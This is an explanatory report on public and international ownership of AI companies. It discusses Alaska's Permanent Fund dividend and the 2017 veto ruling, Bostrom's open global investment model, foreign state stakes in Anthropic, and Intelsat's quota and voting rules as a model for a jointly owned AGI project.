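By December 2026 the government had announced no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, that Trump answered "I might" when TIME asked him about taking one. He ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies in the same interview, according to TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. In late November he said that he would have loved a stake in Nvidia but worried about an insider-trading lawsuit, then added that it was probably not too late. CBS News notes that he personally owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, which the White House says outside institutions manage for him.

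The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Sanders's bill lapses when the current Congress ends, so he would have to reintroduce it. He was in line to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee if Democrats won, according to Radar Online's *Bernie Sanders Says 'Extremely Bold' Democratic Agenda Will Take on Oligarchy* (2026), but tax bills normally go through the Finance Committee. Trump could also veto the bill, and an override needs two-thirds of both houses. Sanders's post-election essay, *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough*, pressed for a 5% wealth tax on billionaires that would pay $12,000 to a working-class family of four.

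The new majority may do more to slow Trump's deals than to advance Sanders's bill. DeHaven expects it to investigate the existing stakes, and some Democrats have already asked for documents on several of them. They want to know what keeps the government's investments from influencing its permits and rules, and what happens to taxpayers' money if the companies fail. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so the government could also buy them on the open market. It would have to pay for them, and the founders' majority would leave it almost no say in the company.

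## The Alaska Permanent Fund: how secure a citizens' dividend has been

Sanders modelled his bill on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid nearly every resident a dividend each year since 1982. Alaskans have roughly the kind of claim that a public AI fund would give Americans. The fund has grown to about $83 billion, and spending its capital would require a constitutional amendment. The dividend has no such protection. A governor halved it in 2016, and in 2026 it was $1,200, about a third of what the formula in state law would have paid.

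### From oil royalties to a yearly payment

In the mid-1970s Alaskans expected large oil revenues. Governor Jay Hammond believed the money belonged to future generations as well as his own, and he wanted to keep the state from wasting it. An ordinary law couldn't set it aside, because Alaska's constitution forbids dedicating state revenue to a special purpose. The delegates who wrote that rule in the 1950s considered earmarking "a fiscal evil", as the Alaska Supreme Court recounts in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). They wanted legislators and governors to weigh every use of public money against the others each year. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to make an exception for the Permanent Fund.

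The amendment requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties, lease rentals and similar receipts into the fund. The state may use this money, called the principal, only for investments that produce income. The income goes into the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". The legislature has used this exception to put the income in a separate account, the earnings reserve, which it can spend through the ordinary budget.

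The dividend comes from an ordinary statute. The legislature's first plan, in 1980, would have paid long-standing residents more than newcomers, but the US Supreme Court struck it down for violating equal protection. The first payments, in 1982, were $1,000 for everybody.

Under the formula, the state takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, sets aside half for dividends, and divides that by the number of eligible residents. Since 21% of five years' income equals 105% of an average year's income, total dividends come to about 52.5% of an average year's income. If the fund earned $4.6 billion a year, the state would pay out about $2.4 billion, or roughly $3,800 to each of 630,000 people.

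The state owns all of the fund's investments and manages them through a public corporation. Residents have no shares to sell or leave to their children, and someone who moves from Anchorage to Seattle loses the dividend.

### The veto and the lawsuit

After oil prices crashed, the state could no longer easily afford both its services and the full dividend. In May 2016 the legislature approved the formula amount anyway, an estimated $1.362 billion. In June Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to reduce it to $695.65 million. An override required the votes of three-quarters of the legislators, who met in July but never voted on one. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022 instead of about $2,000. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the decision was "by far" his most difficult as governor, but necessary to ensure future dividends.

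State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" allowed the legislature to dedicate the fund's income by statute, and that the dividend law had done so. By their argument, the money should have moved to the dividend account automatically, leaving no budget item for the governor to veto. A lower court ruled against them, doubting that the amendment's supporters would have weakened the governor's control of the budget with such a vague phrase.

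The Supreme Court upheld the veto in August 2017 on a more basic ground. Neither side disputed that the fund's income is state revenue, so the ban on dedicating revenue applied unless the 1976 amendment had lifted it. The justices found that the amendment had lifted it only for money going into the fund. The constitution exempts dedications "as provided in" the fund's section, which provides only for the 25% of mineral receipts that goes into the fund. The justices held that the phrase about other laws could at most permit further dedications, not provide them. They thought it merely let the legislature put the income somewhere other than the general budget, such as the earnings reserve.

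The court also looked for evidence that anyone in 1976 had intended the amendment to allow the fund's income to be dedicated permanently. Two committee chairs had written of giving future legislatures "maximum flexibility" over the earnings, including the option of paying a dividend. The plaintiffs could not point to any legislator who had proposed permanent dedication, and nothing on the ballot or in the newspapers had indicated to voters that the amendment would allow it. The court concluded that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

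The formula therefore remained in statute but bound no one. In the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*, one of the plaintiffs complained that the governor and the legislature could now ignore a mandatory law.

In a 1983 opinion, the state attorney general's office warned that paying dividends without a yearly budget vote would arguably be unconstitutional. The legislature held such a vote every year from 1982 on, and for more than three decades it approved the formula amount. Residents therefore had little reason to ask whether they had a legal right to the money or received it only because the legislature customarily approved it.

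### A thousand dollars in 1982 and in 2025

Since 2017, the legislature has set the dividend in each year's budget negotiations. It chose $1,100 that first year (Hughes, 2017, *PFD amount announced*). The table shows the payments since 2021, from sources including the Juneau Empire's *Revenue Department announces 2021 PFD amount* (2021), the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024), and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The figures for 2022, 2024 and 2026 include energy relief.

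| Year | Payment per person | Election year? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,114 | No |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | No |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | No |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Yes |

The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported that legislators had approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. High oil prices explain part of this, including the extra $200 in 2026. But residents can punish a low dividend mainly by voting against whoever approved it, which politicians have most reason to fear just before an election.

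The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, although American prices had more than tripled. It was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation (Sabbatini, 2026, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*). The formula would have paid about $3,800 that year (Fortune, 2025), so a family of four received $4,000 instead of about $15,200.

In April 2026 a committee of the Alaska House tried to restore the formula dividend, again about $3,800 each. The dividend would have cost $2.4 billion, in a state that usually has $6 to $7 billion of unrestricted money to spend, according to KTOO's *House committee OKs $3,800 dividend that would spend half of state savings* (2026). The plan relied on taking more than $1.4 billion from the state's main savings account, which requires a three-quarters vote in both houses. Three Republicans from the minority helped remove the withdrawal from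 the budget, and the House set the dividend at about $1,500. Its minority leader, DeLena Johnson, predicted that the amount would only go down from there, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). The final budget had $1,000 plus the $200 in energy relief. The governor could not have raised it, because he may cut budget items but not increase them.

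### Why the capital survived and the payment didn't

Legislators need a two-thirds majority in both houses and then the voters' approval to spend the fund's principal, but they can cut the dividend through the ordinary budget. The governor can also cut it by veto, unless three-quarters of legislators vote to override.

Legislators also have a strong reason to cut the dividend. The fund's earnings pay for 50% to 60% of state operations. In 2026 the state drew roughly $4 billion from the fund, and the $1,000 dividend used about a sixth of that, leaving $3.3 billion for services. Paying the formula amount would have left about $1.6 billion, and Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax to fill the gap. With some school buildings falling apart, Bert Stedman, who co-chairs the Senate Finance Committee, asked whether people wanted schools for their children or large dividend cheques (KTOO,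 *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, 2026).

Gary Stevens, the Senate president, argues that residents still receive the rest of the money as services that they would otherwise pay for through taxes. He is right about Alaskans as a group, but the cut takes a larger share of income from poorer residents. Losing $2,800 a year takes 14% of the income of someone who earns $20,000 and 1.4% of the income of someone who earns $200,000. Economists compare cutting the dividend to a regressive tax for this reason.

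Alaska broke the dividend formula because it was short of money, while voters could still remove everyone responsible. This differs from the commitment problem, in which a government becomes too powerful for its residents to restrain. An AI fund would face the same budget pressure, and possibly a much more powerful government as well.

### The dispute over a new formula

In January 2026 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed writing a new dividend formula into the state constitution. The state could have drawn at most 5% of the fund's value each year, with half going to dividends and half to services. According to KTOO's *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula* (2026), this would have paid about $3,200 per person at first. Dunleavy also proposed merging the earnings reserve with the principal and introducing a temporary statewide sales tax. Legislators rejected the package.

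Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*, reports that Walker, who was running for governor again, suggested ending the dividend with one payment of $10,000 to each recipient. With more than 600,000 recipients, this would cost over $6 billion. The payment would equal ten years of dividends at the 2025 rate, but less than three years' worth under the formula. Someone who expects the legislature to keep paying $1,000 or less might reasonably take the money, though their children would get nothing.

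Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, the Democrat who won the election for governor in November, has called it "magical thinking" to promise a $4,000 dividend without new taxes (KYUK, *Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins pitches himself as a changemaker in Alaska governor’s race*, 2026). The state's long-term deficit is around $2 billion. Kreiss-Tomkins has also proposed a constitutional amendment on the fund. Keithley (2026), who writes for the campaign Alaskans for Sustainable Budgets, was soon discussing what it should contain in *The Weekly Top 3 (11.16.2026)*.

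### Which rules an AI fund could copy or change

Sanders's bill would protect the yearly payment no better than Alaska does, because Congress would have to approve the spending each time. A payout rule in the US Constitution would be much safer, but it would need the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A state can put such a rule in its own constitution, as Minnesota did in November 2026. Its voters approved an amendment that requires the state's Permanent School Fund to pay schools 4.5% of its average value over three years, according to WJON's *School Fund Amendment Passes With Strong Voter Support In Minnesota*. The Minnesota House had passed the measure 134 to 0, but that fund holds only $2.3 billion and paid schools $58 million last year, so legislators had little to lose by giving up control. Alaska's legislators would be giving up control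 of a large part of their budget.

The wording of a payout rule matters as much as its legal rank. Wielechowski lost partly because the 1976 amendment did not plainly exempt the fund's income from the ban on dedicating revenue. An AI fund's rule should state that payments need no yearly vote and that no president or governor can veto them. It should probably also base payments on the fund's value instead of its income. If the fund's AI companies distributed no dividends and the fund couldn't sell shares, Alaska's formula would pay nothing. Sanders's bill forbids sales to finance payouts. A rule like Minnesota's can work for such companies if the fund may sell shares. Averaging the fund's value over three years also softens a crash. If a fund worth $100 billion for two years fell to $60 billion in the third, a 4.5% payout would fall from $4.5 billion to $3.9 billion, a cut of 13% instead of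 40%.

If people held individual accounts, a legislature couldn't take the money back through the budget. If Alaska had divided the fund's $83 billion among the roughly 640,000 people who received the 2017 dividend, each would have about $130,000. The state would need new revenue to replace the fund's earnings, and it could still tax the accounts, but it would have to pass a law to do so. Seizing the accounts outright would violate the federal ban on taking private property without compensation.

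The drawback of giving people their own shares is that they can sell, spend or lose them. An AI fund that gave everyone shares in its first year could also leave out everybody born later, unless it kept some back. If Alaska had given out all its shares in 1982, Alaskans now under 44 would have had to inherit theirs or go without. Hammond created the fund for future generations, and a pooled fund serves them better because no one living can sell it.

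A compromise would be to give each citizen a unit in a pooled fund. Holders couldn't sell their units, but would have a property right to their share of each year's payout. New citizens would also receive units, which would slightly dilute the existing ones. This would work only if the law creating the units didn't make the payments "subject to appropriation", because otherwise holders would be in the same position as Alaskans.

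Recipients would also need a way to enforce the right. In Alaska, the court heard the three plaintiffs' arguments in full, and three other residents filed a brief in support, but the plaintiffs lost because the constitution did not contain the right they claimed. Even a clear right might not be enough if the money is in the public treasury, since Alaska's constitution, like the federal one, allows no withdrawals without an appropriation. A judge could agree that each resident was owed $3,800 and still be unable to order the payment. If independent trustees held the money outside the treasury, a judge could order them to pay, and a legislature that wanted to cut the dividend would have to pass a law taking money out of the trust.

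## Open global investment: shares for foreigners and poorer countries

Alaska's dividend and Sanders's proposed fund are both for residents only. The simplest present claim for everyone else is a share that anyone can buy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases a system of governance on such shares in his 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. In his model, one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide. These companies have stronger internal governance than ordinary ones. The host government regulates them but makes it difficult for itself to seize them, and states add international agreements where they can.

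Bostrom describes open global investment as roughly the status quo, and says he isn't highly confident in it. He offers it as a comparison for proposals to nationalise AI or to create a new international body to build it.

### One company or several

Bostrom's fullest example is a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp. It lists on a stock exchange, and individuals and state investment funds around the world buy shares. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, may also buy them, perhaps up to 20% per country. All shares earn profits, but they carry one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Everyone can buy the one-vote shares, while the company might reserve the others for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI.

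The voting rules could matter more than the open sale. If the company issued 900 one-vote shares to the general public, along with 99 ten-vote shares and a single 1,000-vote share, the public would receive 90% of the profits and have 31% of the votes. The owner of the 1,000-vote share would receive 0.1% of the profits and have 35% of the votes.

Governments would help AGI Corp get far ahead, for example with subsidies, limits on competitors' access to chips, and permission to buy those competitors. A company with no close competitor can pause to test a dangerous system without losing its lead. But these policies would deliberately create a capability gap, leaving foreign shareholders dependent on a company that no other could match.

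In the other version, several companies compete without such favours, much as they do now. Foreign investors can buy shares in all of them, so they don't have to guess which will win. But a company that pauses for safety may lose the race. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions.

### A national project, a CERN or an Intelsat

Bostrom compares his model with three alternatives: an American government project like the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like the physics centre CERN, and a body like Intelsat, the satellite consortium that governments owned jointly.

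| Model | Owners | Who pays | Bostrom's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Anyone with money to invest | Investors | Poorer people have little influence |
| American national project | The US government | US taxpayers | It excludes 95.8% of the world's people |
| CERN-style laboratory | Member governments | Their taxpayers | It would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies |
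| Intelsat-style body | Member governments, by investment | Mostly governments | It needs a treaty and has no private owners to defend it |

He sees two advantages in an Intelsat-style body. Other countries might find an official partnership of governments more legitimate than an American company, and they might negotiate better tax terms. By default, a company pays most of its tax to its home country, so foreign shareholders in an American company share only what remains after US tax.

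To show that open investment is fairer than a national project, Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96.

This comparison holds for profits but not for votes, at least at Anthropic. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the seven founders together own about 10% of the company. If the other 90% is distributed as unequally as shares in general, the coefficient for profits is about 0.92. But the founders have 50.1% of the general vote, and if the remaining votes are distributed the same way, the coefficient is almost 0.96. By Bostrom's measure, influence over Anthropic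 would be about as unequal as over a project that belonged only to Americans.

### Property law and broken treaties

Bostrom's main legal argument is that property rights in the United States are more secure than its international commitments. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war unless both sides ended it. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped develop, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense.

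A Senate-ratified treaty gives more security, but Congress can override it with a later statute, and the other country then has no remedy in American courts. Some treaties also have no legal effect in the United States until Congress passes legislation to implement them. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of compensation for seized property covers foreign shareholders, who can sue in American courts.

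Bostrom admits there have been exceptions. During the Depression the government cancelled clauses that entitled creditors to payment in gold, and the Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four. Japanese Americans lost property when the government interned them during the Second World War, and Congress did not approve payments of $20,000 to each survivor until 1988. Sanctions laws also let presidents freeze foreigners' assets. He argues that such cases are rare and controversial.

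One of Bostrom's examples of a broken treaty weakens his argument for property law. The Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868) guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, but the United States seized the land in 1877 after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million under the Fifth Amendment. The property protection he relies on therefore took 103 years to work, and it produced money instead of the land. The Sioux have refused the money, which has grown to around $2 billion.

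Shares might not have helped Britain much either. If it had owned a third of an American atomic company in 1946, Congress could still have banned the company from passing technology to foreigners. Britain would have kept its shares and profits but would not have got the bomb. Bostrom expects a similar problem with AI. The United States might restrict sales of its best systems, so rivals such as China could have good reason to continue their own projects even if they owned American shares and trusted American courts. He thinks a chance to invest might make rivals race a little less urgently. It could persuade them to step back only if the danger of racing became overwhelmingly clear.

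### Making seizure expensive

The American government has great power over private companies that matter to national security. Defence contractors sell mainly to the government, which can demand priority for its orders and station its own staff in their factories. Bostrom thinks AI companies may be easier targets for seizure because they employ few people for their size and voters may blame them for unemployment. He suggests several protections against seizure.

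The weakest safeguards for foreign shareholders are pledges by political leaders not to nationalise the AI companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Treaties could back up these pledges. The companies can also lobby, and they can put some intellectual property in overseas holding companies, as oil companies do in unstable countries.

Other protections are physical. A company could keep data centres and copies of its model weights abroad, so that a government that seized its American offices would not get everything. However, storing the weights in more places would also give thieves more places to steal them from. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres. If twelve countries had keys, and the computers ran only while at least five sent regular approval messages, at least eight countries would have to withhold approval to stop them.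 The keys would protect investors only as long as American officials with physical access to the computers couldn't disable the approval requirement.

Bostrom emphasizes giving influential people a stake. If American politicians, executives and pension savers own AI shares, they have a reason to oppose confiscation. Their opposition would protect foreigners only if the government had to treat all shareholders alike. A law that forced foreigners to sell would cost American shareholders little and might let them buy the shares cheaply. Congress passed such a law against TikTok's Chinese owner in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it against a free-speech challenge. European governments have also suspended foreign owners' rights at Eurodif and Nexperia.

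Sanders's bill poses a different kind of threat because it would halve the stakes of American and foreign shareholders alike. Both could challenge it in court, but foreign shareholders could not have voted in the elections for the Congress that passed it.

### Objections from Bostrom's readers

In the online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that the profit motive corrupts companies, as it did in tobacco and fossil fuels, and that whoever runs a company can use it for private ends. Bostrom replied that officials and heads of charities abuse their positions too, and that governments could still regulate AI companies or ban harmful products. He also says in the paper that AI may affect shareholders' lives so much that they care about more than profit.

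Shareholders may approve a dangerous model when the harm would fall mostly on other people. Imagine a model that would earn $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage around the world. The expected damage is $100 billion, twice the profit. Shareholders who own 1% of the world's wealth would bear only about $1 billion of that expected damage. Unless courts made the company pay for the damage, they would gain by approving the release, and regulation would have to stop it.

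Bostrom's answer to such cases is that a dangerous project would need the approval of both the company and the host government, whereas a national project needs only the government's. This is a safeguard for Americans, who elect the government. But both vetoes are held in the United States, and foreign shareholders can't use either. Their own governments could regulate AI products at home or seize any of the company's data centres on their territory.

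Other critics doubted that the United States could credibly guarantee anything under Trump. Bostrom pointed to continuing foreign demand for American assets and to the yields on 30-year Treasury bonds, which were not high by historical standards. Those yields are good evidence that investors expect the United States to pay its debts, but much weaker evidence that it would let a foreign state keep a large stake in a technology it considered vital to its security.

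Another reader pointed out that China, the other likely host, offers investors weaker legal protection. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would fit his model only if foreign investors could rely on their rights. His reply clarifies the definition but gives investors no reason to trust shares in a Chinese company.

The objection that drew the most agreement came from a reader who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. The reader complained that the model rewards founders and early investors who, in the reader's view, had made human extinction more likely. Bostrom was reluctant to penalise people retroactively for following the existing rules, but he said governments could add higher tax rates, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as total rates stayed well below 100%.

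### Which foreign states own shares now

When Bostrom wrote, Alphabet and Meta were already public companies, but investors could buy into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI only by negotiation. Since then Anthropic has listed its shares, and xAI has become part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. OpenAI is still private. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering, or about $16 billion of shares, for ordinary investors. Outside the United States, it offered shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and parts of Europe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). People elsewhere had to wait until trading began, and they still need a broker with access to the Nasdaq.

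State funds invested earlier. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, owns about 1% of Anthropic after investing more than $4.5 billion since 2025, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). At the offer price, 1% was worth about $15 billion. If GIC holds ordinary Class A shares, it has about 0.7% of the general vote. It may have more influence as a business partner, since it agreed in August to help Anthropic build data centres.

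Less is publicly known about the other stakes. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Neither investor is known to have a board seat at any of the three companies. Norway's state fund owns small stakes in thousands of listed companies, including Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

American law makes it easier for foreigners to buy a share of a company's profits than a share of control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews purchases that give foreigners control of an American company. In companies with sensitive technology, it can also review smaller stakes that come with a board seat, confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. A foreign investor with 10% or less of the votes and purely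 passive intentions generally avoids review. If CFIUS sees a danger, it can cap the foreign stake, limit its votes or recommend that the president block the deal. Rival powers could not buy the 20% stakes that Bostrom would allow them without the US government's consent.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has a bargaining position close to that of the follower in the opening example. The Korea Times lists it among the seven companies that bought Anthropic's Class N stock in the private sale. TSMC therefore has a present claim on the profits of a customer that depends on its chips, but Class N shares carry no vote on general matters.

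### A low-income country buys 0.1%

A hypothetical country of 20 million people has an average income of $750, well inside the World Bank's low-income group. Its national income is $15 billion and its government spends $3 billion a year. The table compares that budget with the price of 0.1% of Anthropic at different times. The first valuation comes from the reader who declined to invest, and the next three from The Business Times. The last, which includes employees' stock options, comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

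| Time | Value of Anthropic | Price of 0.1% | Share of the country's annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First funding round | $1 billion | $1 million | 0.03% |
| 2023 | $5 billion | $5 million | 0.2% |
| 2025 | $183 billion | $183 million | 6% |
| Last private valuation, 2026 | $965 billion | $965 million | 32% |
| Public offering, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | 50% |

An early buyer would own less than 0.1% today, because Anthropic has issued many new shares since. But the country probably couldn't have bought in, because a private company chooses its investors. By the time the public could buy the shares, they cost half a year's public spending. Even a 0.1% stake would be less than half the country's share by population, because its people are about 0.25% of humanity.

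If the country borrowed the $1.5 billion at 8%, it would owe $120 million a year in interest, or 4% of its budget. With no dividends, the government would have to sell shares, cut services or borrow more to pay the interest. If the share price halved, the loss would equal a quarter of a year's budget. If Anthropic became worth $20 trillion and issued no more shares, the stake would be worth $20 billion, or $1,000 for each person, more than a year's income.

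Buying shares in only one company is risky. Bostrom suggests that investors spread their money across every company that might win. But Sanders's estimate implies that AI companies are worth $14 trillion, so buying 0.1% of them would cost $14 billion, almost the country's entire annual income. With $1.5 billion, the country could buy only about 0.01% of each.

The country would have about 0.07% of Anthropic's general vote, which could double if the founders' special share is cancelled. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if the company holding that share has fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share is cancelled. But even 0.14% would not be enough to elect anyone. The right to sue Anthropic's directors over the public benefit would be more useful, since the country's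 stake would far exceed the $2 million minimum.

### A fund for countries that can't afford shares

Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and that in an ideal case a vehicle under United Nations control might own some. The more detailed plans he cites, for sovereign wealth funds and debt-financed public investment, are mainly for national governments. A poor country usually pays more to borrow than a rich one, so a debt-financed plan that makes sense for Britain could ruin a country like the one above.

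Someone else would therefore have to pay. Rich governments could contribute money, or AI companies could contribute shares, as Altman reportedly suggested they do for the American government. Suppose the fund received 1% of Anthropic, worth $15 billion, on behalf of the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries, or about $21 each. If the company grew to $20 trillion without diluting the fund, paying out 5% of the stake's value each year would provide $10 billion, or about $14 per person. A 1% stake in all AI companies, together worth $14 trillion, would cost $140 billion, about two-thirds of what rich governments gave in foreign aid in 2024.

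Like Sanders's fund, the AI Growth Bond that Clare, Manning and Dennis mention would depend on dividends. It would need rules for selling shares in companies that pay no dividends, and for whether the money goes to governments or directly to their citizens.

A fund set up as an American trust could defend its shares in American courts but would be subject to any new law Congress passed. An international body would be more independent of Congress, but CFIUS might review its purchases. If 50 countries each put a 0.1% stake in Anthropic into one fund, the fund would own 5% of the company and have about 3.5% of the general vote. That might be enough for managers to be willing to talk to it, but if it tried to influence how the company developed AI, it could no longer claim to be a passive investor.

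Distributing money from a fund that holds shares also carries much less risk of spreading dangerous capabilities than transferring the technology itself. Adan and colleagues want benefit sharing to combine redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer, and controls on the spread of dangerous capabilities. The last two can conflict, because a country that receives a powerful model may misuse it or fail to protect it from theft.

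Bostrom considers whether poorer countries might not need shares. If AI created astronomical wealth, a single owner could make everyone on Earth rich by giving away 0.1% of an enormous fortune, and at least one of today's investors is probably that generous. He doubts that anyone should count on this, partly because people and governments may behave differently after such a transformation. Counting on it would also leave the poorest countries relying again on a gift, not even a promised one, from someone who no longer needed anything from them.

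So far none of these ideas seems to have produced a fund that owns AI shares on behalf of poorer countries. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund for AI, but the fund was meant to help countries get computing power, data and training. The closest existing institution is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns shares and is supposed to benefit all of humanity. Its directors decide how much of its money goes to people in low-income countries.

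## Intelsat and the proposal for a jointly owned AGI project

Foreign governments that buy shares in an American AI company get part of its profits but almost no say in its decisions. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Bostrom compares with his own model, gave its members both profits and a say. The United States and its allies set it up in 1964 to build the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Each member's share of the ownership matched its share of the costs and votes. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that governments build AGI in a similar way.

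### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States had a large technical lead and faced no serious pressure from its allies to share, so it could have built the satellite network alone, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study from Forethought, the research group that also published MacAskill's proposal. But the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also impress developing countries. AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, planned its own satellite network, but that network would mainly have served the busy routes between rich countries. In 1962 Congress therefore created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations.

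The United States also needed partners for practical reasons. A satellite call from New York to Paris passes through a ground station at each end, so the French had to build a station or let someone else build one. The satellites also needed radio frequencies, and each country had one vote in the body that allocated them. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and decided to bargain as a group. The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to the Europeans.

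### Quotas, charges and votes

Members based each country's share, or quota, on estimates of its long-distance telephone traffic. These included long domestic calls, which helped the United States because of its traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original quotas as 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, 3.75% for Canada, 2.75% for Australia and 2% for Japan. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%.

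The members expected the network to cost $200 million, with the United States paying $122 million and Britain $16.8 million. Anyone who used the satellites paid a charge. Part of it covered running costs, and the rest went back to the owners in proportion to their quotas. A country with 2% of the ownership and 2% of the use got back about as much of this second part as it paid in, while a country with 2% of the ownership and 4% of the use paid the difference to the other owners. Members could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts royalty-free, except those related to rockets, which can also carry nuclear weapons.

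A committee ran the system, and each member's votes equalled its quota. A country needed a quota of 1.5% for its own seat. Smaller members could combine their quotas, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway together had exactly 1.5%. Most decisions needed a simple majority, so the United States could pass them over everyone else's opposition if enough members attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. For the decisions that mattered most to building the first global system, this margin fell to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within 60 days.

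Suppose the United States wanted a particular type of satellite for that system. The table shows what would have happened with the original quotas.

| Members voting with the United States | Total votes | First 60 days (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | Fails | Fails |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| Britain and Canada | 73.15 | Fails | Passes |
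| Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |

The Europeans could therefore delay the decision for 60 days, but the Americans could then pass it with the three allies they had brought in. The other members together had only 39 votes, so they could not pass anything against the United States. Forethought notes that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, but members negotiate differently when they know who would win a vote.

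When new members joined, everyone else's quota shrank proportionally, but the newcomers could hold a total of no more than 17%. The American share could therefore fall only to 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%, still a majority. At that point, Canada, Australia and Japan would have had about 7.1 votes combined, so the United States would have needed at least one country besides those three to pass the decision in the table.

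### The 1973 agreements and privatisation

The 1964 agreement was temporary. It committed the members to negotiate a permanent one, which had to protect their investments and give every government a chance to influence general policy. The talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973.

The agreement in Intelsat (1971) greatly reduced American power. It tied each member's ownership share to its actual share of use. No member could cast more than 40% of the board's votes, however much of the system it owned, and the other governors divided any votes above that limit equally. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of 20, the United States could no longer pass an important decision alone, and 17 other governors could overrule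 it. It needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision. COMSAT, which had managed the network for the members, had to give up that role by 1979.

According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the new agreement needed approval from two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half the quotas, so it could have refused the new agreement and kept the temporary one in force indefinitely.

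According to Forethought, the United States accepted a smaller role partly because its negotiators wanted a quick deal in 1964 and promised to renegotiate later to get one. One reason for the hurry was that companies planned to lay new cables across the Atlantic by 1966, which might have made satellites unprofitable. The negotiators also expected the American lead to shrink anyway, and they cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of geostationary satellites. These stay above one point on the Earth, so they work with simpler ground stations that poorer countries could afford.

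In Intelsat, the United States kept its promise to share power even when it had the votes to break it. But it still needed foreign ground stations, did not expect its lead to grow, and did not stand to gain trillions of dollars by breaking the promise.

Intelsat's members could also take disputes to arbitration under the UK Parliament's *Agreement on Arbitration supplementary to the Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements* (1965), in force from November 1966. From 1973, a panel of three arbitrators could issue binding rulings. A two-thirds majority of an assembly in which each country had one vote could expel a member that broke its obligations.

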